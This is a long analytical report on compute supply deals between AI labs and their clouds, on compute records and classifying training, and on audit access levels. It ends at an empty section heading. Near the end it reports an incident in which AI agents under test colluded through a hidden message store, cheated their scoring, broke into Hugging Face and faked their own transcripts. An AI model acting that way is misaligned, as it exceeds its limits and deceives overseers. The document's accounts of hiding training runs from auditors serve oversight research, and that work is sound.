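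Anthropic has taken this route by using four kinds of chip and several clouds, and Werner calls its position "managed dependence". But an alternative supplier helps only if it has spare machines, and Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", as Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic could probably move a small share of its work quickly, so it can use its other suppliers to resist a small price rise. It would struggle to replace Amazon altogether, because moving all its Trainium work elsewhere would require another provider to have an enormous number of chips free.

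### Other explanations of the same deals

Financing is the most serious rival explanation to hold-up. Anthropic needed far more compute than it could pay for in advance, and its suppliers had better credit. Semafor's *Anthropic needs a co-signer* reports that the debt for Anthropic's chips would pay 4.75–5% interest on the part backed by Broadcom, while rates of 8.75–9% were under discussion for the part backed only by Anthropic's credit. On $31 billion of debt, a gap of about four percentage points comes to more than $1 billion a year in interest.

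If financing is the main reason for the ties, suppliers should lend their credit even where the assets are not specific, and the ties should loosen as labs gain their own access to capital. Hold-up alone would predict neither. Google has guaranteed leases for former crypto-mining companies that already had large power supplies, across ten projects totaling 2.4 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*. Financing also explains the contracts at Nscale and Lambda well, since both need a customer's firm promise to borrow money for new sites. It explains Amazon's and Google's contracts with Anthropic poorly, because both companies can borrow cheaply without Anthropic's promise and still obtained large minimum commitments with almost no exit. The need to protect dedicated capacity explains those clauses better.

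Anthropic's stock-market listing will test whether new capital makes the company less dependent on its suppliers. It raised tens of billions of dollars in November 2026 and said the money could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding. So far, its suppliers have kept investing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft arranged to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Some of that was not new money, because Google's purchase reduced the amount it had agreed to make available later.

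Anthropic is also setting up its own data centres, called Anthropic Direct. It leases the chips, and partners provide and run the buildings. Forlini reports that the aim is to depend less on suppliers that are also competitors, which is what a firm worried about hold-up would do. Easier credit makes the plan possible, so the plan fits both explanations. For auditors, this would mean the lab gains more control over the machines, and possibly over their records, while the big clouds hold a smaller share.

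A shortage of chips could also explain much of this. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, and when demand outran its supply it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at considerably higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Scarcity leads buyers to sign early and lets sellers insist on long terms. If scarcity is the cause, contracts for standard chips should be about as long as those for custom chips, which is roughly what the Nscale and Lambda terms show. New contracts should become shorter once supply catches up, which hold-up theory does not predict as long as the software and sites remain specific. Nobody can test that prediction yet, because demand still exceeds supply. Scarcity explains the early booking better than it explains Amazon's term, which lasts until 2036, several generations of chips from now.

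Some deals may be meant to shut out competitors, and competition authorities have examined this possibility. A provider might want to keep a leading lab away from rival clouds, or keep chips away from rival labs. Fear of hold-up gives two partners a reason to protect themselves from each other but little reason to harm anyone else, so clauses that restrict dealings with third parties would be good evidence that a deal is meant to exclude competitors. The FTC staff found some, including limits on labs' freedom to pass benefits to rival clouds. Exclusivity is harder to interpret, because a provider that has built a supercomputer for one lab may demand it only to keep the machine busy.

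The more recent deals mostly suggest that providers are not trying to deny their rivals compute. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing when it could not supply enough. Amazon finances both OpenAI and Anthropic, Google sells its chips to a lab that competes with its own, and SpaceX rents out machines it could use to train Grok. Smaller labs may still find less capacity for sale, even if no one intends this, since Anthropic alone had signed for about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases by November 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

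## Compute records and what they show

A compute record is any record of who used which chips, for how long and how intensively. When a lab rents chips, the company that runs them knows which machines it assigned and how many hours it billed, and it usually measures how much power the machines drew and how much data passed between them. If a lab says it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications), some of these records would provide a good check on that claim, while others would provide almost none. Their value also depends on whether the lab could have changed them.

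### Five layers of record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts what cloud providers can know about a customer into five layers, based on conversations with providers and on their published privacy policies. Telemetry in the table means automatic measurements of running equipment. A node is a single computer, usually with several AI chips, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes.

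| Layer | Examples | Does the provider already collect it? | How a customer could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, internet addresses | Yes | By giving false details |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster telemetry | Power use, traffic between nodes | Yes | By changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
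| Node telemetry | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | By changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | Nothing to falsify unless someone collects it |

When a lab rents its chips, the provider holds everything in the table except the code and data, which stay under the lab's control.

Identity is the easiest layer to fake, but a well-known lab would gain little by doing so because so few customers rent on that scale. Finding out who is behind an order can be harder. For example, the paperwork for Anthropic's leased chips may name the financing vehicle instead of the lab, which an auditor would expect to see. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from banks, which trace high-risk customers to whoever ultimately controls them.

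Billing data is the most reliable type of compute record. Customers can hardly alter it, and when the lab and the cloud provider are independent companies, they have reason to correct each other's mistakes, because the lab doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't use and the provider wants payment for all the hours it supplied. Charges between departments of one firm lack this check, since an error costs the firm as a whole nothing.

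Providers collect cluster telemetry mainly to find faults, and some collect node telemetry too. They keep these records as long as the law or their own business requires. An auditor who arrives a year after a training run may therefore find the invoices but not the detailed measurements.

Providers design their services so that they normally can't inspect a customer's code and data. Their terms allow staff to look only if the customer permits it, the health of the cluster requires it, or the law compels it.

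The table's last column covers only what a customer could do, and whoever operates the machines can do much more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the operator controls the software that reports a chip's built-in measurements. The operator could invent readings, or replay old ones while the chip does something else. Lambda's telemetry about Anthropic's jobs comes from a company separate from the lab, but Google's telemetry about Google DeepMind's jobs comes from the firm under audit, so an auditor would want some other measurement to check it against.

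### Telling training from other work

An auditor who knows only that a lab used 40,000 chips for three months can't tell what the chips were doing. They could have trained one large model, trained a hundred small ones, or answered customers' questions (inference). The difference matters legally because, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing rule with a compute threshold counts training, and none imposes duties on inference.

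Workload classification means working out from records what kind of job was running. The crudest method uses billing data alone. A customer who rents tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network for months is probably training a large model. Better methods use patterns in telemetry. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep its chips busy at a steady rate, pass data between nodes in regular patterns, and exchange little data with the internet.

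Heim and colleagues also cite a classifier that told AI jobs apart across ten neural network architectures with 95% accuracy, using a public research dataset of measurements from over 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier separates training from inference. Heim and colleagues warn that research in this area used few hardware setups and more uniform software than a commercial cloud would have.

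Even 95% accuracy may be too low in practice. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs that the lab must report, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds. It would correctly flag 19 of the 20 runs and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980 jobs. Most of the flags, 49 of 68, would be false accusations against customers.

Newer tests are better at distinguishing training from other work, which matters to auditors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses once-a-second readings from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, it separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. It also worked on chip models missing from its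 training data. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs when the classifier had not been trained on that disguise.

The tests limit what an auditor can conclude from this, because no machine in them had more than eight chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands. The result also holds only if the counter readings have not been falsified. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that a working system would need a tamper-resistant way of reading the counters, signed transmission of the readings, and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software. A cloud provider can supply much of this when it monitors a tenant, because the tenant doesn't control the underlying machine, but a lab that operates its own chips controls the whole system.

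An auditor can measure a chip's power use directly, without using the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models left out of its training. The clearest sign of training was the step in which the chip updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip draws power differently than it does during the calculations around it. The method requires someone to have physical access to the individual chip, and probably to stay on site.

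*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a single meter for the whole building is enough to detect AI training. The chips in an ordinary large training run stop to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same pace. The paper's method follows this rhythm even as it drifts. With a meter that takes two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false alarm rate. An electricity company's billing meter, which typically records use over intervals of several minutes or longer, would miss the rhythm.

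The weakness of this result is that all the power data were simulated. Measurements from whole facilities are proprietary, so the companies that auditors would want to check hold the data needed to test the method. Kimpson and colleagues also stress that the meter detects a rhythm and not training itself. Large batches of ordinary inference, or machines that only read in users' prompts, might produce a similar rhythm. Even with the most effective disguise they simulated, the meter detected 87% of training runs within a day. In a small real experiment, training with that disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

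### Reinforcement learning looks like serving users

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for all of these methods. In this training, a model makes many attempts at tasks, called rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and the system adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing a rollout is the same kind of calculation as answering a user, and *Jet-RL* (2026) notes that developers typically run rollouts on the same software they use to serve customers.

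According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating rollouts, not updating weights. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that recent systems increasingly run the two steps at the same time on separate hardware. A cloud provider could then see one group of machines that is plainly training and a much larger group that is generating rollouts but seems to be serving customers.

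None of the three 2026 tests included reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures don't cover it. If reinforcement learning rollouts made up 80% of a run of 10²⁶ operations and a classifier labelled them all as inference, the provider would report a training run of only 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

An auditor might still be able to distinguish rollouts from user requests. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the training system launches rollouts in batches whose contents are known in advance, while user requests arrive in unpredictable bursts. The model also keeps changing during training, so the system has to repeatedly copy new weights to the machines that produce rollouts. An auditor with network records could look for machines that receive regular large transfers from the training machines and have little contact with the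 public internet.

Nobody appears to have tested how reliable these signs are. Rollouts in which a model practises using websites would produce outside traffic, and a large set of evaluations would produce batches without any training. An older sign, close links between chips working on different batches of data, is unlikely to help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes training's need for these links as its main difference from inference, but separate rollouts don't need them either.

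### Counting operations

Compute accounting means estimating from compute records how many operations a customer or a training run consumed. The basic formula is:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

A chip's peak rate is the most operations it can perform in a second, and its utilisation is the share of that peak it reaches in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

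Suppose a lab runs 40,000 chips for 90 days at 35% utilisation, and each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is 40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. That is just over the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, which the government revoked in January 2025.

Billing data gives the number of chips and the billed time almost exactly, but utilisation is much less certain. Here, lowering the utilisation estimate from 35% to 32% brings the total just below 10²⁶ operations. The peak rate can also mislead, because many chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and an invoice doesn't record which the lab used.

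A footnote in Heim and colleagues' paper estimates that reaching 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The footnote doesn't state a rate per chip, but its figures imply about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, the same chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶. Auditors should therefore ask for the assumed rate before they accept any such estimate.

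Providers can replace the assumed utilisation with measurements. Chips have counters that record the work they do, and the flow of data to and from memory gives a second estimate. Power use also helps, although it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations. Heim and colleagues call a total based on measurements "empirical compute" and one based on the hardware assigned to a customer "theoretical compute". Both are upper limits for any one training run, since the customer may have used some of the operations for something else.

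An upper limit is most useful when it is low. If a small developer's total at its only supplier is 10²⁵ operations, it can't have trained a model there with 10²⁶. For the largest labs, the limit rules out almost nothing. The 325,000 or so Nvidia chips that Anthropic reportedly rents from SpaceX would pass 10²⁶ operations in about ten days at the rates used above. An auditor of a lab that size has to know how it divided its compute between jobs, which raises the classification problem again.

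#### A run split over three suppliers

If the lab divides the 1.1 × 10²⁶ run equally among three suppliers, each records about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the reporting threshold. Each record is accurate, but no supplier can tell from its own total that the run was large enough to report.

How easily one supplier could become suspicious depends on how the lab divides the work. If the lab trains at each supplier in turn for 30 days, each one sees all 40,000 chips running. At that speed the job would cross 10²⁶ operations in 83 days, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to track the rate of computing as well as the total. If the lab uses all three suppliers at once, each sees only about 13,300 chips, which would take 248 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. But the three sites would have to keep exchanging results, and providers meter the data entering and leaving their clusters.

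Labs have ordinary reasons to use several suppliers, as Anthropic's list of contracts shows, so splitting work among them isn't evidence of evasion. But an auditor who gets records from only one supplier could badly underestimate the compute used in a run. The auditor needs a complete list of suppliers, which usually only the lab has. Providers could also pool their figures in a way that protects customers' privacy, as Heim and colleagues suggest. Rahman and Tajdari observe that this would work only if each provider could reliably recognise training on its own chips.

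### What the records leave out

Even perfect accounting and classification wouldn't show which model a training run produced. A record might show that someone ran a large training job on certain chips from March to May, but not whether the result was the model the lab released in July or one it never announced. It also wouldn't show whether the training data included stolen books or instructions for making pathogens. Safety tests are especially hard to identify because they mostly consist of a model answering questions, so their power use looks like that of any other inference.

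*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking a developer into two tasks, confirming that its declared jobs were what it said they were and confirming that it ran no undeclared ones. Compute records are much better suited to finding undeclared jobs. If a lab's declared jobs add up to 8 × 10²⁵ operations and its suppliers measured 1.1 × 10²⁶, the auditor can ask about the remaining 3 × 10²⁵. To confirm what a declared job was, somebody has to examine the code and data.

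#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing could let an auditor learn specific facts about a job without seeing the code, data or model. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that hides what runs inside it, even from the machine's owner.

To verify a safety test this way, the lab and the auditor could first agree on a test program. The lab then loads its model and the program into the protected environment, and the hardware computes a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. After the test runs, the chip uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement containing the hashes and the score. The auditor checks the signature and the program's hash to confirm that this exact test gave this score on a model with this hash. If the lab also proves the hash of the model its customers use, the auditor can confirm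 that customers are using the model that was tested.

A similar method could cover training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proof-of-learning, in which a developer regularly saves the model's weights during training and records which data it used between saves. A verifier can then rerun a few segments and check that they produce the saved weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which a customer who has paid for work on a company's secret model recomputes parts of that work inside a protected environment and compares the results with the provider's records. The comparison has to allow small differences because different chips round numbers differently. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips also sign statements of how much computing they have done. These statements would replace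 the assumed utilisation in the accounting formula with a figure that is hard to forge.

Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel already include trusted execution environments, and by 2024 cloud providers were increasingly offering them to customers. Heim and colleagues wrote that year that nobody had fully validated using them to check AI workloads in production, and that work on training lagged behind work on finished models. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that the approach could in principle reveal more than any other technical method, but that it still had unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges. They expected that a determined party could get around it until research advanced considerably. For now, the approach is better suited to helping a lab voluntarily support its claims to auditors than to detecting deception.

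A signed statement is also only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. This is a modest concern when a specialist cloud runs Nvidia chips, although Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic, and a bigger one with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. If Google issued the signing keys for its own chips, an auditor of Anthropic would be relying on a company that designs the chips, runs much of the data centre and is one of the lab's largest shareholders. Independent inspection of the chip's design would reduce that dependence, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to build the verifying component from open designs that anyone can examine.

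### What providers learn from partner labs

Cloud providers that own part of a lab can know far more about it than their compute records contain. The FTC staff study found several ways that information passed from the labs to Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

More than one partnership gave the provider access to core parts of the lab's intellectual property, such as model specifications, development methods and ways of testing models. In some cases, the provider also had rights to test this intellectual property or sell products based on it. One provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. In at least one partnership, the companies also exchanged employees, who could spend most of their time working with the other firm. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

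Providers also received commercial information. At least one could see how many customers were using the lab's own service, which competes with the provider's resale of the same models, and one received weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. Providers learned about the labs' future computing needs too, and one described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for planning chips, networks and data centres several years ahead.

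A lab that only rents chips discloses much less to its provider. The provider knows the size of the order and the hours, and probably has the telemetry, but it has no contractual right to see the lab's revenue or how the lab designs its models. It learns more if the lab also sells models through the provider's marketplace. FTC staff noted that a provider can see how customers there use any lab's models, whether or not it has invested in the lab.

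For an auditor, a partner company differs most from an ordinary cloud provider in what its staff know beyond the compute records. Engineers from a partner who helped a lab speed up its training may know which model ran on which cluster, and perhaps whether the lab cut its safety tests short. Lambda's staff would be much less likely to learn this from Anthropic's rental alone. But the partner's knowledge is in meetings, emails and people's memories rather than in a log that an auditor could copy, so the auditor would have to interview the engineers. Their employer owns shares in the lab and has probably promised to keep its secrets.

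## Audit access and its degrees

An auditor can interview a partner's engineers or copy a provider's telemetry only with someone's permission. Audit access covers the systems, records, people and time that an outside auditor may use, and what the auditor may publish afterwards. It has five terms:

- What the auditor may examine, such as released models, unreleased models, internal documents, staff or compute records.
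- How deeply the auditor may look. With compute records, this could mean anything from one annual total to the telemetry of every chip.
- How long the access lasts, and whether the auditor can come back with new requests.
- Who sets the questions.
- What the auditor may publish, and who can cut material from the report.

One restrictive term in an audit agreement can undermine the rest, even if they are generous. An auditor might spend a year reading a lab's logs, but if the lab must approve every sentence of the report, the public learns little more than the lab would have told it anyway.

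The depth of access to a model has standard names. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines black-box access as being able only to send a model questions and read the answers. With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal values. White-box access includes the weights, design, training data and development documents.

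### Testers, inspectors and embedded evaluators

Most outsiders who examine frontier models today are contracted testers, or evaluators. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, for instance to find out whether it could help someone hack a company. An outside auditor checks the lab's claims about itself, which may involve testing a model but also reading records and questioning staff. The same organisation can do both jobs. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which could mean either.

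A government inspector has legal power to demand answers. The FTC used this power when it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google and their partner labs to hand over their contracts. Government testing bodies may lack it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the labs, so its position is closer to a contracted tester's.

Financial auditors may read the same invoices as compute auditors, but for a different purpose. They could confirm that a lab paid for 100 million chip-hours and recorded the cost in the right year without checking what the chips computed. They also work under much older rules on independence. In other industries, an audit firm's independence comes into doubt when one client supplies more than about 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An AI auditor would struggle to stay below that share because there are so few frontier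 labs.

The newest role is the embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes outsiders who work inside the company with access "comparable to an employee's". They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and speak directly to staff. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will be the first. Such access would suit an audit of training runs well, since the evaluator is present during the run.

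An evaluator that works inside a lab may or may not be independent of it. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work but wants pooled or government money to replace its payments in the long term. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that set out minimum conditions: frontier labs should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture helps companies and governments deploy AI, so whether it meets the second condition depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic.

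### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme for grading audits, with four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the lab's word and so can be more confident in the conclusion. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more auditing, but the paper is clear about what the lower levels miss.

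| Level | Typical length | Evidence about compute | Can it find an undisclosed training run? | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The lab's statements about its training | No | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Compute allocation records, samples of training logs | No | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
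| 3, high | Several years | Detailed logs and compute accounting, with cryptographic proof | Major runs, if the accounting is good enough | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, signed statements from the hardware, surprise inspections | Even fairly small ones | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor tests several versions of one system through the lab's ordinary interface and can switch off the system's safety filters. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor accepts most of the lab's other claims without checking them.

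Level 2 adds months of work, grey-box access and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor repeats a sample of the lab's tests to see whether the lab ran them as described, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. This can reveal that a lab was sloppy or published only flattering results, but it would probably miss a lab that was deliberately hiding something.

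At level 3, everything the lab does is in scope unless there is a reason to leave it out, the auditor can examine any system or decision, and someone other than the lab pays for the audit. At level 4, auditors assume that the lab is trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect data centres at short notice and take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and whistleblowers can earn a bounty for reporting compute that the lab left out of its accounts. This level is modelled on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues expect that governments would have to take part. If the lab rents its chips, inspectors would also need access to its providers' buildings.

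Only level 1 was clearly feasible when the paper appeared. Level 2 required standard methods and better ways to protect labs' secrets. In September, Anthropic wrote that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The dates for levels 3 and 4 depended on large investments beginning soon.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The cost estimates are very loose, but even several million dollars a year is small compared with a frontier lab's other expenses. Anthropic, for example, initially agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or about $1.7 million an hour.

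#### Where compute enters

Compute allocation records, which auditors receive at level 2 and above, show which teams or projects the lab assigned its chips to. Auditors can use them to check specific claims, such as how much of its capacity a lab devotes to safety research. But the lab writes the records itself, and they may show planned rather than actual use. Brundage and colleagues therefore list undisclosed training runs among the things a level-2 audit cannot detect.

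Compute accounting starts at level 3. In their paper, the term is slightly broader than the estimate of operations described in the last section, because it includes checking that the lab used its computing power as claimed. They consider this technically hard and expect auditors at lower levels to take most claims about compute on trust.

Even at level 3, a lab might deceive its auditors by colluding with another company or corrupting the monitoring system. A cloud provider is an obvious potential partner, since it could supply records that match the lab's false ones. Level 4 is meant to close this gap with signatures made by the chips themselves, though these depend on the chipmaker.

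### Why testing a model cannot rule out a hidden run

A model tester can examine only the models that the lab provides. If the lab has trained another model and kept it for internal use, testing the released one more thoroughly won't reveal it, except perhaps through a lucky clue. A lab's claim to have done no other large training run covers everything its chips did, so an auditor needs to know how much computing the chips could have done and how that capacity was used.

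Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips for a year, or 36.5 million chip-days. It reports using 11 million for training, 17 million for serving customers and 4 million for experiments, which leaves 4.5 million unexplained. The example run in the last section used 40,000 chips for 90 days, or 3.6 million chip-days, so a run of that size could be hidden in the gap. If maintenance logs then show that machines were idle or broken for 3 million of the unexplained chip-days, only 1.5 million remain, too few for such a run.

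An auditor could not narrow the gap in this way by questioning the finished model, no matter how many questions they asked. As with any compute accounting, the calculation holds only if the auditor knows every compute supplier and can tell training from other work.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Labs resist giving auditors deep access, so it would help to know whether auditors can make up for shallow access in other ways. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this on three audit tasks. For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied what the probe could see of the model, how many queries it had to learn from and how large it was. "Compute" in their title means the probe's size, which is the auditor's computing power, not the lab's.

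The lowest level of access gave only the model's final answer. The next added numerical scores showing how strongly the model favoured that answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between question and answer, starting with the one closest to the output. The researchers ran each combination of access, data and probe size 64 times.

The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models to sort inputs into two categories, with gaps of different sizes. Larger probes cut the error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10, and with reasonably large probes, more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor who sees enough of the model's outputs can calculate the gap, so data and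 computing power are good substitutes for deeper access on this task.

The second task was to catch a developer who cheats the auditor by returning the model's answer to a different question. It used 1,500 small classifiers. The researchers scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the final answers, the probe scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the classifiers' numerical scores added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the final answers.

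Lie detection, the third task, used four existing language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The probe had to decide whether a reply was a lie. Most of the benefit of access came from a single hidden layer, the one nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Every further layer added 0.01 or less. Data made up for some of the missing access but not all of it:

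| What the probe had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data helped slightly less than access to one hidden layer. With Mistral, however, extra data could fully replace access to the hidden layers.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for two of the models, the score on one kind of lie dropped to about the level of guessing. More data often made this worse, probably because the probe learned the peculiarities of its training examples. An auditor who doesn't know in advance how a model might lie should expect a score closer to 0.67.

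A lab and an auditor could use results like these in negotiation. An auditor who wants to measure fairness could accept black-box access in exchange for more queries, while one who suspects manipulation should refuse that trade. But none of the three tasks concerned training runs or compute records, and the experiments did not vary access to weights, training data or logs, so they don't show how useful a provider's telemetry is compared with a month of interviews. The manipulation task is the closest parallel, since a lab hiding a run would also be giving auditors a plausible answer to the wrong question. It suggests that auditors would need to look beyond what the lab reports, but it used classifiers with five inputs, so it is weak evidence about a data centre.

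### The Hugging Face investigation

The terms of access matter most after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes in unusual detail what they could and could not do.

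OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must use a specified vulnerability in existing software to retrieve a hidden code. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, so they worked together on ways to cheat the scoring. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

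The investigators had broad access in some ways. OpenAI gave them the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but they could ask for more data and often got it. They couldn't query the main model, an internal research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

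The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, which labs usually keep private. But many ran to millions of words, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to their own AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the attackers. METR noticed no cases of the model lying in its analysis, but acknowledged that it could not rule this out.

The six days of access came in three visits of two days each, though the investigators had originally planned only one visit. At the end of the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which captured roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They told OpenAI that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI invited them back to analyse a larger set that covered a little over 90%. They discovered only on that last visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts. At least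 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained fakes, all apparently small tests. A two-day investigation would have missed the fakes, and the extra days depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

The parties agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question and chose the dates in scope. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of the company's own investigation. It also excluded message boards that agents had used in training since May, and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

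OpenAI itself investigated why its safeguards had failed, and outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked key findings, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company described several warnings it had missed or failed to act on. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the outside investigators who studied the agents' conduct did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and that confirming its claims was outside their scope.

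OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of their work. It limited the published version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. The published report states at the start that, apart from the cuts it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. METR also admitted that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, although they stood by their conclusions.

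They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models, without which they could not have analysed so much material. That amount is within the estimated cost of an entire level-1 audit.

The investigation had the internal records and interviews of a level-2 audit but was much shorter than even a typical level-1 audit. It produced strong evidence about what the agents did but gave the public almost none about how OpenAI had trained the main model. Someone testing only OpenAI's released products could not have examined that model.

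Nearly all the evidence came from OpenAI, which also chose most of it, but one important date had outside support. OpenAI ended the period in scope on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, and Hugging Face separately reported cutting off the agents' access on the same date. As the victim, Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI. Auditors of a training run would value a similar record from someone outside the lab.

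### Why labs limit access

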